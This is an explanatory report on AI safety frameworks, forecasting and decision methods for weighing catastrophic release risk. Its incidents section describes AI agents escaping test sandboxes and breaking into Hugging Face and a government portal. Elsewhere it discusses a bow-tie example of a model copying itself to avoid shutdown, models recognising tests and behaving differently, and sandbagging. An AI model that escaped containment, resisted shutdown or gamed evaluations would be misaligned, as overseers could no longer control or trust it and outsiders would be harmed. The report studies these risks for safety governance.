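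The time from High to Critical was about seven months, and the public warning came less than four weeks before the formal rating. OpenAI had described the Critical level long in advance but had not worked out what to do once a model reached it. The 2025 framework leaves the safeguards for Critical to be specified later, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future step and called for an approach that went beyond the current framework. By then OpenAI had paused some training while it improved its protections.

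The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. In the December post, OpenAI described a High model as one that could develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first ability is close to the Critical threshold. The two levels differ in how many systems the model can attack and whether a person has to help, and the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

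### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Crossing a threshold triggers a demand for safeguards, but someone still has to show that the safeguards are good enough. Other dangerous industries use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

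A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. OpenAI's public statements about Astra can be arranged this way. The main claim would be that releasing Astra does not create an unacceptable risk of severe cyber harm. One supporting claim would be that criminals can't get Astra to help them. The evidence would include a test in which people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help and it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A second supporting claim would be that Astra won't attack anything on its own initiative.

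Laying out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. If each trick works 8.5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten tricks has a 59% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Supporting the first claim therefore requires OpenAI's other protections as well as refusals, such as the software that watches for abuse and the closer monitoring of risky accounts. A proper safety case would also need evidence on how often those protections fail at the same time as the refusals.

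Developers are some way from meeting this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, examined eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found no public plan that put a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of a model.

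### Techniques from other industries

Developers could borrow other risk assessment techniques besides the safety case. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) started from an international standard, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and kept the ten that seemed most useful for assessing unlikely but severe harm to society.

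Some of the ten techniques help people notice risks. Scenario analysis works forward from a possible future, while the fishbone method works backward from a harm by repeatedly asking how it might occur. A taxonomy sorts known risks so that gaps are easier to see. Other techniques help people understand a risk. Causal mapping draws the links between events, and the Delphi technique collects forecasts from experts, who can remain anonymous. Cross-impact analysis examines how each event would change the odds of the others, such as whether one developer's release would lead its rivals to release sooner. The two techniques for deciding whether a risk is acceptable are checklists and the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence.

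The remaining two techniques concern controls, meaning anything that prevents or limits harm. System-theoretic process analysis, which engineers use on aircraft brakes, looks for ways a system can become dangerous even when no part has broken. It is thorough but slow to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with the simpler bow-tie diagram.

To draw a bow tie diagram, a team writes an undesired event in the middle of a page. Koessler and Schuett use the example of a model that copies itself during or just after training. The causes go on the left: the model has access to the training software or to spare hardware, or it persuades someone to give it access. Preventive controls, such as cutting the training computers off from other networks and requiring two people to approve any access, go between the causes and the event. The consequences go on the right, for instance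 that a copy can't be shut down or that nobody notices the event. Reactive controls, such as automatic detection of copies and a rehearsed response plan, go between the event and the consequences.

More elaborate bow ties also show what could weaken each control, which matters because one mistake can disable several controls at once. Suppose that three preventive controls each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if someone also sets up the environment wrongly in one training run out of a hundred and disables all three, the chance of complete failure rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. A plain bow tie would leave this out because, as Koessler and Schuett warn, it does not show interactions between causes and controls. They consider none of the ten techniques sufficient for catastrophic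 risks from AI, and they want developers to combine several with tests of the models themselves.

### Grading the forecasts of capability

Developers have made a few predictions precise enough to check. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal. By "intern" it meant a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

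This looks like an accurate forecast, made eleven months ahead. But OpenAI chose and defined the goal, took the measurements, and could direct its own staff and computing power towards meeting it. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it makes the "few days" sound less impressive.

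Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. His timing was wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's own software, and Anthropic has more reason than almost anyone to use Claude for this. But the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who had dismissed the prediction and planned for little change would have been further off than Amodei.

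In the same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It described systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any computer interface a remote worker can, and work alone for days or weeks. That window is only now opening, so it is too early to judge the prediction. Matching Nobel Prize winners is by far the hardest part to achieve, and there is no agreed test for it.

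*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been graded more fully. In early 2026, its authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, an event predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take about 37 months and happen around May 2028. The authors graded their own work, but the result was unflattering, which makes it easier to trust.

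Outside experts have tended instead to underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked for the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave an average of 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction on other subjects, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute reported that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

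That finding rests on benchmarks, and models often do better on benchmarks than in office work, so the experts may be less wrong about AI's practical effects. But people close to the developers have mostly predicted progress too early, while people further away have mostly predicted it too late. A firm that has to prepare safeguards should worry more about predicting progress too late, because the harm from preparing early is small. For example, if OpenAI had written its safeguards for the Critical level a year too soon, it would have wasted some staff time.

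### Forecasts of harm

Predicting that a model will be able to do something dangerous is different from predicting that someone will get hurt. Whether harm follows depends on who uses the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves, and luck.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters to forecast AI capabilities and the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect that ability before 2030, but a test arranged by the institute found that a model already on the market had it.

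The experts' forecast of the capability was off by at least five years, and a single test was enough to show it. Nobody can yet judge their forecast of harm, because a year without such an epidemic is weak evidence, as is a developer's run of releases without incident. Such a year is almost equally likely whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, so it would take decades without an epidemic to tell the two estimates apart.

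Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Forecasts like this have no track record. A forecaster's record on capabilities isn't much of a substitute, because someone can be right about how fast models improve and wrong about what people, or the models, will do with their new capabilities.

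Safety frameworks mostly do not forecast harm. The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), listed forecasting catastrophic risk among its purposes, along with tracking, evaluating and protecting against it. The 2025 version mentions forecasts, but its thresholds describe model abilities, and it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a probability. This makes the framework easier to apply, but it also means nobody can check later whether OpenAI estimated the risk correctly.

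### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test of their hacking ability at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then searched their records. Anthropic found that its agents had also escaped a test that should have been isolated, and Google and Meta reported cases too. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that came to light within two months, including a break-in at an Australian government health data portal in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. None of these incidents involved a customer misusing a released model.

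Developers had thought about this kind of danger. Koessler and Schuett's bow-tie example from 2023 concerns a model in training, and the first safeguard is to isolate the model from other networks. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that models able to get around monitoring or sandboxes (the closed environments that confine them) could undermine its ability to control every other risk. Google DeepMind extended its framework to large-scale internal use in September 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from developing, storing and using a model.

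OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the company already had the safeguards it needed and was using them on customers' requests but not on its own tests. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous (internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs) and had not monitored every test and training run in which models could use tools.

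The framework's design encouraged this. At the High level, it requires safeguards against misuse before external release and safeguards against the model's own actions before large-scale internal use. Testing counts as neither, so these requirements don't cover it. The framework requires safeguards throughout development only at the Critical level, but no one can know that a model is Critical until it has been tested. A new model may therefore be most dangerous while it is being tested.

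The frameworks exist to prevent disasters that kill thousands of people, and these incidents were nowhere near that serious. A framework can fail to prevent a break-in and still prevent a disaster on that scale. But a more capable model could do far more damage through the same gap, and the developers found many of the earlier cases only because the Hugging Face attack prompted them to look.

The LessWrong critique predicted that misuse would start small and be noticed before anything large happened. It also offered the reassurance that a developer can withdraw a model available only through its own servers. Harm did start small in 2026, but it came from the models' own actions rather than from misuse, and some of it went unnoticed at first. Withdrawing a product from customers also does nothing about a model that hasn't been released.

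OpenAI has since extended its safety planning to more stages of a model's development and use. Its September guidelines call for written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover other kinds of training, or internal and external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and release.

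### When a model recognises the test

All these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

A made-up example shows how much it matters whether a model can recognise tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model would take forbidden actions when it had the opportunity, and suppose that such a model would take one in 5% of tests. If the developer runs 100 tests and sees nothing wrong, it can lower its estimate to less than 0.1%, because a bad model would pass them all only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a bad model would recognise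 every test and behave well throughout. The same 100 clean results would then lower the estimate only to about 5%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it further.

The effect depends on whether the developer is testing a model's abilities or its behaviour. A model might hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, the response is to find ways to draw out the hidden ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The corresponding precaution for behaviour would be to assume that the model will misbehave and rely on containment, which takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

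Models' ability to recognise tests makes one encouraging result for Astra harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a simulation designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI believes it made Astra more trustworthy, and it may be right, but Astra may also have been better at recognising the test. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's guidelines now recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level at which work must stop.

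A bad test result is more reliable than a good one, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on staying within what users had authorised. Developers can still use such tests to stop a release, though a pass has become weaker grounds for approving one.

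## How can a firm weigh a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe?

Even after careful testing, a developer will usually think there is some chance that its model is dangerous, and must decide whether that chance is small enough to accept. Economists and safety engineers have several methods for deciding this, and an invented example makes them easier to compare.

A hypothetical company has finished a model and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous flaw. Releasing the model now would produce $10 billion in total benefits, including those to customers and patients. If the flaw exists, the release would also do $2 trillion of irreversible harm across society, although a real company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for that harm.

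The company could also keep the model off the market for good, which would earn nothing and harm nobody. Or it could delay the release and run more tests. The delay would lose $3 billion of sales, so a later release would earn $7 billion. If the tests found the flaw, the company would cancel the release. For simplicity, the example assumes that rivals do nothing in the meantime.

### Expected value

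The most common method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that the ISO 31000 guideline advises organisations to rank their risks in this way. If B is the benefit of the release, p the probability of the flaw and H the harm, then:

Value of releasing now = B − pH

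The expected harm is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. Subtracting this from the $10 billion benefit gives releasing now an expected value of −$10 billion. The break-even probability of catastrophe is the benefit divided by the harm, or 0.5%. If the choice were only between releasing now and never releasing, the company should withhold the model.

One weakness of using an average is that the company will never lose $10 billion. It will either gain $10 billion or take part in a disaster that costs the world a net $1,990 billion. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses and survives each fire, but an average is a poorer guide to a gamble that people can lose only once.

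The other weakness is that the result depends on small differences in p. At 0.4% the release would gain $2 billion on average, and at 0.6% it would lose $2 billion, but no existing test of an AI model could distinguish 0.4% from 0.6%.

### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote about irreversible decisions in 1974, and so, separately, did Claude Henry. Their problem was whether to build on wild land now or wait. If people build, they can't get the wilderness back, but if they wait, they can still build later, when they know more about what the land is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set the two approaches side by side and showed that they lead to the same formula. For a company deciding about a model, it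 is:

Option value = E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold])

E means the average over all possibilities. In the first term, the company learns whether the model is flawed and then picks the better action. In the second, it has to pick one action now, using averages. Learning before choosing can't lead to a worse choice on average, so the option value is never negative. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used only the second term.

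In the example, releasing the model after the delay is worth $7 billion if it is sound and −$1,993 billion if it is flawed. Withholding it is worth $0 either way. If the tests find every flaw, the first term is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 0 = $6.93 billion. Without any tests, a later release would be worth 7 − 20 = −$13 billion on average, so the company would withhold the model, which makes the second term zero. The option value is therefore $6.93 billion, and delaying is the best choice.

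Releasing immediately is sometimes better than waiting. If the chance of a flaw were only 0.1%, releasing now would be worth 10 − 2 = $8 billion and delaying about $7 billion. If the company couldn't wait, it should release the model whenever the risk is below 0.5%. The option to wait lowers that threshold to about 0.15%, because above that the tests save more than the $3 billion they cost.

Real tests miss things. If these tests catch 80% of flaws, there is a 0.2% chance that the model is flawed and passes anyway. Delaying is then worth:

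0.992 × 7 − 0.002 × 2,000 ≈ $2.9 billion

That is still better than releasing now or never releasing. But if the tests caught less than about 65% of flaws, the company would do better to abandon the model than to release it after it passed. A company can estimate this percentage by planting flaws and counting how many its testers find. The estimate will be too high if the real flaws are harder to find, or if the model recognises the tests and behaves well during them.

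The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that people gain nothing by waiting if further information can't resolve their ignorance. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value benefits to the rest of the world. The same could be true for AI, where a company might make a much bigger mistake by leaving out harm to outsiders than by leaving out option value.

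### Learning by releasing

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives over time whether or not a project goes ahead. This is reasonable for a forest, where biologists can study the plants while the builders wait, but less so for AI, because developers learn a great deal from how customers use a model.

Economists who study the pace of AI adoption disagree partly because of this assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about the risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2024) finds that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn from real-world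 use, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

As a compromise, the company could release the model to a few customers first. Suppose this trial replaces the laboratory tests, costs the same $3 billion, covers 5% of customers and reveals any flaw. If harm grows in proportion to the number of customers, a flawed model would do $100 billion of harm during the trial. A 1% chance of that costs $1 billion on average, so the trial is worth 6.93 − 1 = $5.93 billion, about twice as much as the laboratory tests that catch 80% of flaws.

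But if a single customer could cause the whole $2 trillion of harm, the trial has an expected cost of $20 billion and is worth −$13.07 billion, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, cites an older warning that a trial is a real option only if the downside is limited, the firm has a credible right to go ahead later, and it will face a meaningful decision then. A trial of a bank's customer service system usually meets those conditions. A trial of a model that could help someone design a virus may not. The Hugging Face break-in showed that even an internal test can harm outsiders.

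A developer that plans many models also has to decide when to pause for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing early with pausing later for the same length of time. Early research protects more of the models that follow, but some of it stops applying as models become more capable. In the paper's equations, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of the knowledge still applies after a capability gain of ΔF, where d measures how quickly the knowledge loses value. If d were 0.5, 61% of the knowledge would still apply after a gain of one unit and 37% after a gain of two.

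If old knowledge stays useful and research is equally productive at every stage, pausing early is best. But stronger models might make safety research much more productive, in which case a later pause could be better despite the extra risk in the meantime.

### Limits on the chance of ruin

Safety engineers often begin with a limit on the probability of disaster and look for the most useful design that stays within it. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation regulators want manufacturers to show that a failure severe enough to destroy an aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

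As a rule for the company, this would be:

Choose the most valuable action for which P(catastrophe) ≤ L

Suppose the company sets L at 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Releasing the model now carries a 1% risk, a hundred times L. Delaying for tests that catch 80% of flaws would cut the risk to 0.2%, still twenty times L. The company could release the model only if the tests caught at least 99% of flaws.

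A limit like this prevents the company from using a large profit to justify a gamble. But it ignores how useful a model is, so a slightly better chatbot and a model that could cure a common cancer would have to meet the same limit.

A limit on the risk of each release doesn't control the total risk either. If ten developers each made 50 releases at the 0.01% limit, the total would be about 5%. A company that wants its 50 releases to carry a total risk of no more than 0.1% has to keep each one to about 0.002%.

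Nobody yet knows how to show that an AI model meets such a limit. A company would need about 30,000 similar releases without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the risk per release is below one in 10,000. Nuclear engineers can estimate small risks without such a long record by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which they know from decades of use. AI developers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model.

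### When the probability could be wrong by a factor of a hundred

The company's 1% is a guess, and the true risk could plausibly be between 0.1% and 10%. The best choice changes across that range, as shown by the expected values below, in billions of dollars.

| Chance of a flaw | Release now | Delay, tests find every flaw | Delay, tests catch 80% | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
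| 1% | −10.0 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 10% | −190.0 | 6.3 | −33.6 | 0 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the company should release the model now. At 1%, it should delay release to run tests, even if they miss a fifth of flaws. At 10%, it should delay only if the tests are nearly perfect, and otherwise abandon the model.

If the company considers the three figures equally likely, their average is 3.7%, and the expected harm from releasing now is $74 billion, nearly four times as much as at the middle figure of 1%. Delaying for the 80% tests would be worth about −$8 billion. A risk ten times higher than the middle estimate adds far more expected harm than a risk ten times lower removes, so a company that isn't sure of the risk should be more cautious than its middle estimate suggests.

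### Choosing without a probability

Sometimes the people who have to decide can't defend any probability, or can't agree on one. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a method for such cases in 1951, which decision theorists call minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded if the company had known the facts:

Regret = value of the best choice in that situation − value of the actual choice

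The company works out the largest regret that each choice could lead to, then makes the choice for which that figure is smallest.

If the model turns out to be sound, releasing now would have been best, so delaying has a regret of $3 billion and never releasing has a regret of $10 billion. If it turns out to be flawed, releasing now has a regret of $1,990 billion. With perfect tests, the company should delay, because delaying has a regret of at most $3 billion, the lowest maximum of the three options.

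If the tests can miss a flaw, the worst regret from delaying is $1,993 billion, and by this measure the company should never release the model. That holds even if the tests miss only one flaw in a million. Ignoring probabilities is useful when nobody knows them, but here it ignores what the company knows about how good its tests are.

In robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, planners test a proposed plan against many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and change it until it performs acceptably across the whole range. They don't have to agree on which future is most likely.

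In the example, delaying to run tests that catch 80% of flaws loses money on average if the chance of a flaw is above about 1.7%. The company can't rule that out, so it should look for a better plan. If the tests caught 97% of flaws, delaying would make money on average even at a 10% risk. The company can therefore set a target for its testers without settling on a probability.

The planners did have to choose a range for the chance of a flaw. If they had allowed for a 50% chance, the tests would have needed to catch about 99.6% of flaws. Executives who want to release the model would have a reason to keep the range narrow, and a reader could not tell from the calculation that they had done so.

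### Fat tails

So far we have assumed that the harm would be exactly $2 trillion. It could be much less or much more, and the worst cases may matter most.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) made this argument about global warming. A probability distribution has a "fat tail" if probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme (in Weitzman's definition, more slowly than exponentially). Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is twice as tall as the tallest person you know. Deaths in wars are a common example of a fat tail, because the worst wars have killed many times more people than ordinary ones.

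Weitzman argued that the less people know about a risk, the more probability they should give to extreme outcomes. If they knew exactly how variable the climate was, they might be able to treat extreme warming as almost impossible. But they have to estimate the variability from a limited record, so they have to allow for more variability than the record suggests. He used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, plus an allowance for gases escaping from warming soils, to estimate a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "unbelievably crude".

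Under the economist Martin Weitzman's assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected benefit of protecting against the worst outcomes becomes infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, he had to put a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The right policy then depends heavily on that value, and nobody knows how to choose it.

A simpler version of the problem can arise for the company. Suppose there is still a 1% chance of at least $2 trillion of harm, but the harm could be worse:

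P(harm > x) = 1% × ($2 trillion / x)^a

The tail is fatter when a is smaller. To see how much the worst cases matter, the company can count every harm above some ceiling as equal to the ceiling, and then raise the ceiling. If a is 2, the expected harm is $38 billion with a ceiling of $20 trillion and $39.8 billion with a ceiling of $200 trillion, and it never exceeds $40 billion. If a is 1, the expected harm is $66 billion with the lower ceiling and $112 billion with the higher one, and it has no upper limit, because every further tenfold increase in the ceiling adds another $46 billion.

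Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, has names for these two patterns. Under "weak tail dominance" extreme events matter a lot but the answer eventually settles down, and under "strong tail dominance" it never does. In his reply to Weitzman, he argues that strong tail dominance requires special conditions. He works through a case in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and people value consumption according to c^(1−α)/(1−α), where a higher α (always above 1 here) means a greater dislike of risk. Expected value is then finite only if:

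2 + k − α > 0

The theorem doesn't apply with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, where the left side is 1, but it does apply with α = 3.5 and k = 1, where the left side is −0.5. So it applies only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

Nordhaus also thinks the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad leads to absurd conclusions. Under that assumption, people would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in ten billion or unimaginably smaller. He adds that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If nobody can prevent the worst outcomes, they are no reason to prefer one policy to another.

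Nordhaus looked for strong tail dominance in the ancient climate record and in historical collapses of consumption. He thinks the climate record puts an upper limit on warming, and he found that the tail of the consumption collapses was not fat enough. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun". Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the formal theorem.

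Nordhaus is right that expected losses can't be infinite in a finite world, and that includes the company's. But Weitzman's practical warning still applies, because the ceiling on losses has an enormous effect when a is close to 1, and AI developers have no equivalent of the ancient climate record to help them set it. Even a moderately fat tail can change the decision. With a = 2, a flaw does $4 trillion of harm on average, and delaying for the 80% tests is worth −$1.1 billion instead of $2.9 billion.

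### What experts can add

A firm first needs to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unmitigated?* that past data are little help because many AI risks have never materialised, and the systems change so quickly that old incidents are a poor guide to future harm. The alternative is to ask experts. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies do this with the Delphi technique, which lets experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and then revise their own.

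In the largest exercise of this kind on AI risk, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks.

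The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks remained above 5%. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. For comparison, a nuclear reactor that just met the American benchmark would have a 0.05% chance of core damage over five years.

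These figures are probably too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers, and the experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one of them defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so most of the difference could come from the definition.

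The company also can't put 21.5% into its formula, because that figure covers the whole world for five years and the company is deciding about one model. If the risk came equally and independently from 50 releases by all developers, each would carry about 0.48%. This is just below the example's break-even probability of 0.5%, which assumes that a catastrophe does $2 trillion of harm. If it does $100 billion, the minimum in the survey, the expected harm is about $0.5 billion, far less than the $10 billion profit. A company that runs its own survey should therefore ask how likely several sizes of harm are, up to the worst.

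Surveys are good at showing how much experts disagree and where. In the Delphi study, they differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were, particularly for risks with no history, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. A company that reported only the average to its board would hide this disagreement. The experts also compared the risks with and without safeguards, and thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by a little under half. If safeguards cut the risk from the company's model by the same proportion, they would prevent about $9 billion of expected harm.

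### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

A critic might tell the company that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation, and that civilisation is worth $100 quadrillion. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the critic would conclude that the company should abandon the model. If the company reduced the probability a thousandfold, the critic could make the stakes a thousand times larger. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then veto anything, including safety measures. For example, someone could oppose withholding the model by claiming a tiny chance that doing so would doom humanity.

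Expected value is open to serious objection when probabilities are very small, and no method resolves the problem perfectly. A rule of ignoring every risk below one in a million would let a firm split a large risk into many small ones and ignore them all. It is better to weigh each probability by the evidence for it. One based on test results and a known way for the harm to happen deserves more weight than one that somebody made up to win an argument. The firm should also look for equally well-supported dangers in withholding the model.

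A 1% risk isn't tiny. Most people wouldn't board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and families insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. The objection to planning around tiny probabilities applies to one-in-a-billion speculation, and it would be a mistake to use it to dismiss risks that developers and their own experts put at 1% or more.

### Delay has victims too

If a company delays a model that would help find cures, some people will die because of the delay. They are harder to identify than the victims of a disaster, but they matter just as much.

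In the example, delaying with perfect tests is better than releasing now by 6.93 + 10 = $16.93 billion. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, the delay would lose its advantage if it caused about 1,700 deaths, on top of the benefits already counted. A model that brought forward an important medicine by a few months could plausibly save that many people.

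In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this argument much further. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die unless something prevents it, and a superintelligence might. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence increases their average life expectancy even with a 97% chance of catastrophe, provided the survivors live more than about 33 times as long as they otherwise would.

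Bostrom doesn't offer that as an acceptable level of risk, and his later models also include factors such as safety progress and the smaller value of each extra year in a very long life. In those models, accepting a high risk is still often the better choice. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other critics object that, by the simple calculation, killing 97% of people would be justified if it let the other 3% live for a very long time. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will also accept much less risk, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent those generations from existing.

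The argument is weaker for a company with one model to release, because a cure depends on laboratory work and clinical trials that take years. Delaying a model by three months may therefore delay the cure by much less. The company can also give medical researchers restricted access while it tests the model's other abilities. Even Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is consistent with a short delay for testing. The deaths are a strong reason to keep delays short and to stop testing once further tests would teach little.

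### What each method would have the company do

If the company thinks the chance of a flaw is 1% and has no way to learn more, withholding the model has a higher expected value than releasing it. The answers below apply if the company can delay release and test the model.

| Method | Tests find every flaw | Tests catch 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with the option of waiting, 1% risk | Delay, then release if the model passes | Delay, then release if the model passes |
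| The same, averaged over risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Delay, then release if the model passes | Never release |
| Ruin limit of 0.01% | Delay, then release if the model passes | Withhold until the tests catch 99% |
| Minimax regret | Delay, then release if the model passes | Never release |
| Robust decision making, risks from 0.1% to 10% | Delay, then release if the model passes | Withhold until the tests catch about 97% |
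| Expected value with a moderately fat tail (a = 2) | Delay, then release if the model passes | Never release, by a narrow margin |

All the methods rule out releasing the model now, and with perfect tests they all lead to the same decision. They lead to different decisions when the tests miss a fifth of flaws, which is closer to the situation of real developers. The company should therefore invest in better tests before debating which method to use. At a 1% risk, going from tests that catch 80% of flaws to tests that catch all of them is worth about $4 billion, more than the total cost of the delay.

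## Why does a firm's own calculation leave out most of the harm?

Every method in the release example ruled out releasing the model immediately, but each counted harm to everyone. A company's managers answer mainly to its owners, who can lose no more than the company is worth. In a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm can be what economists call an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the firm and its customers.

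### What the company can lose

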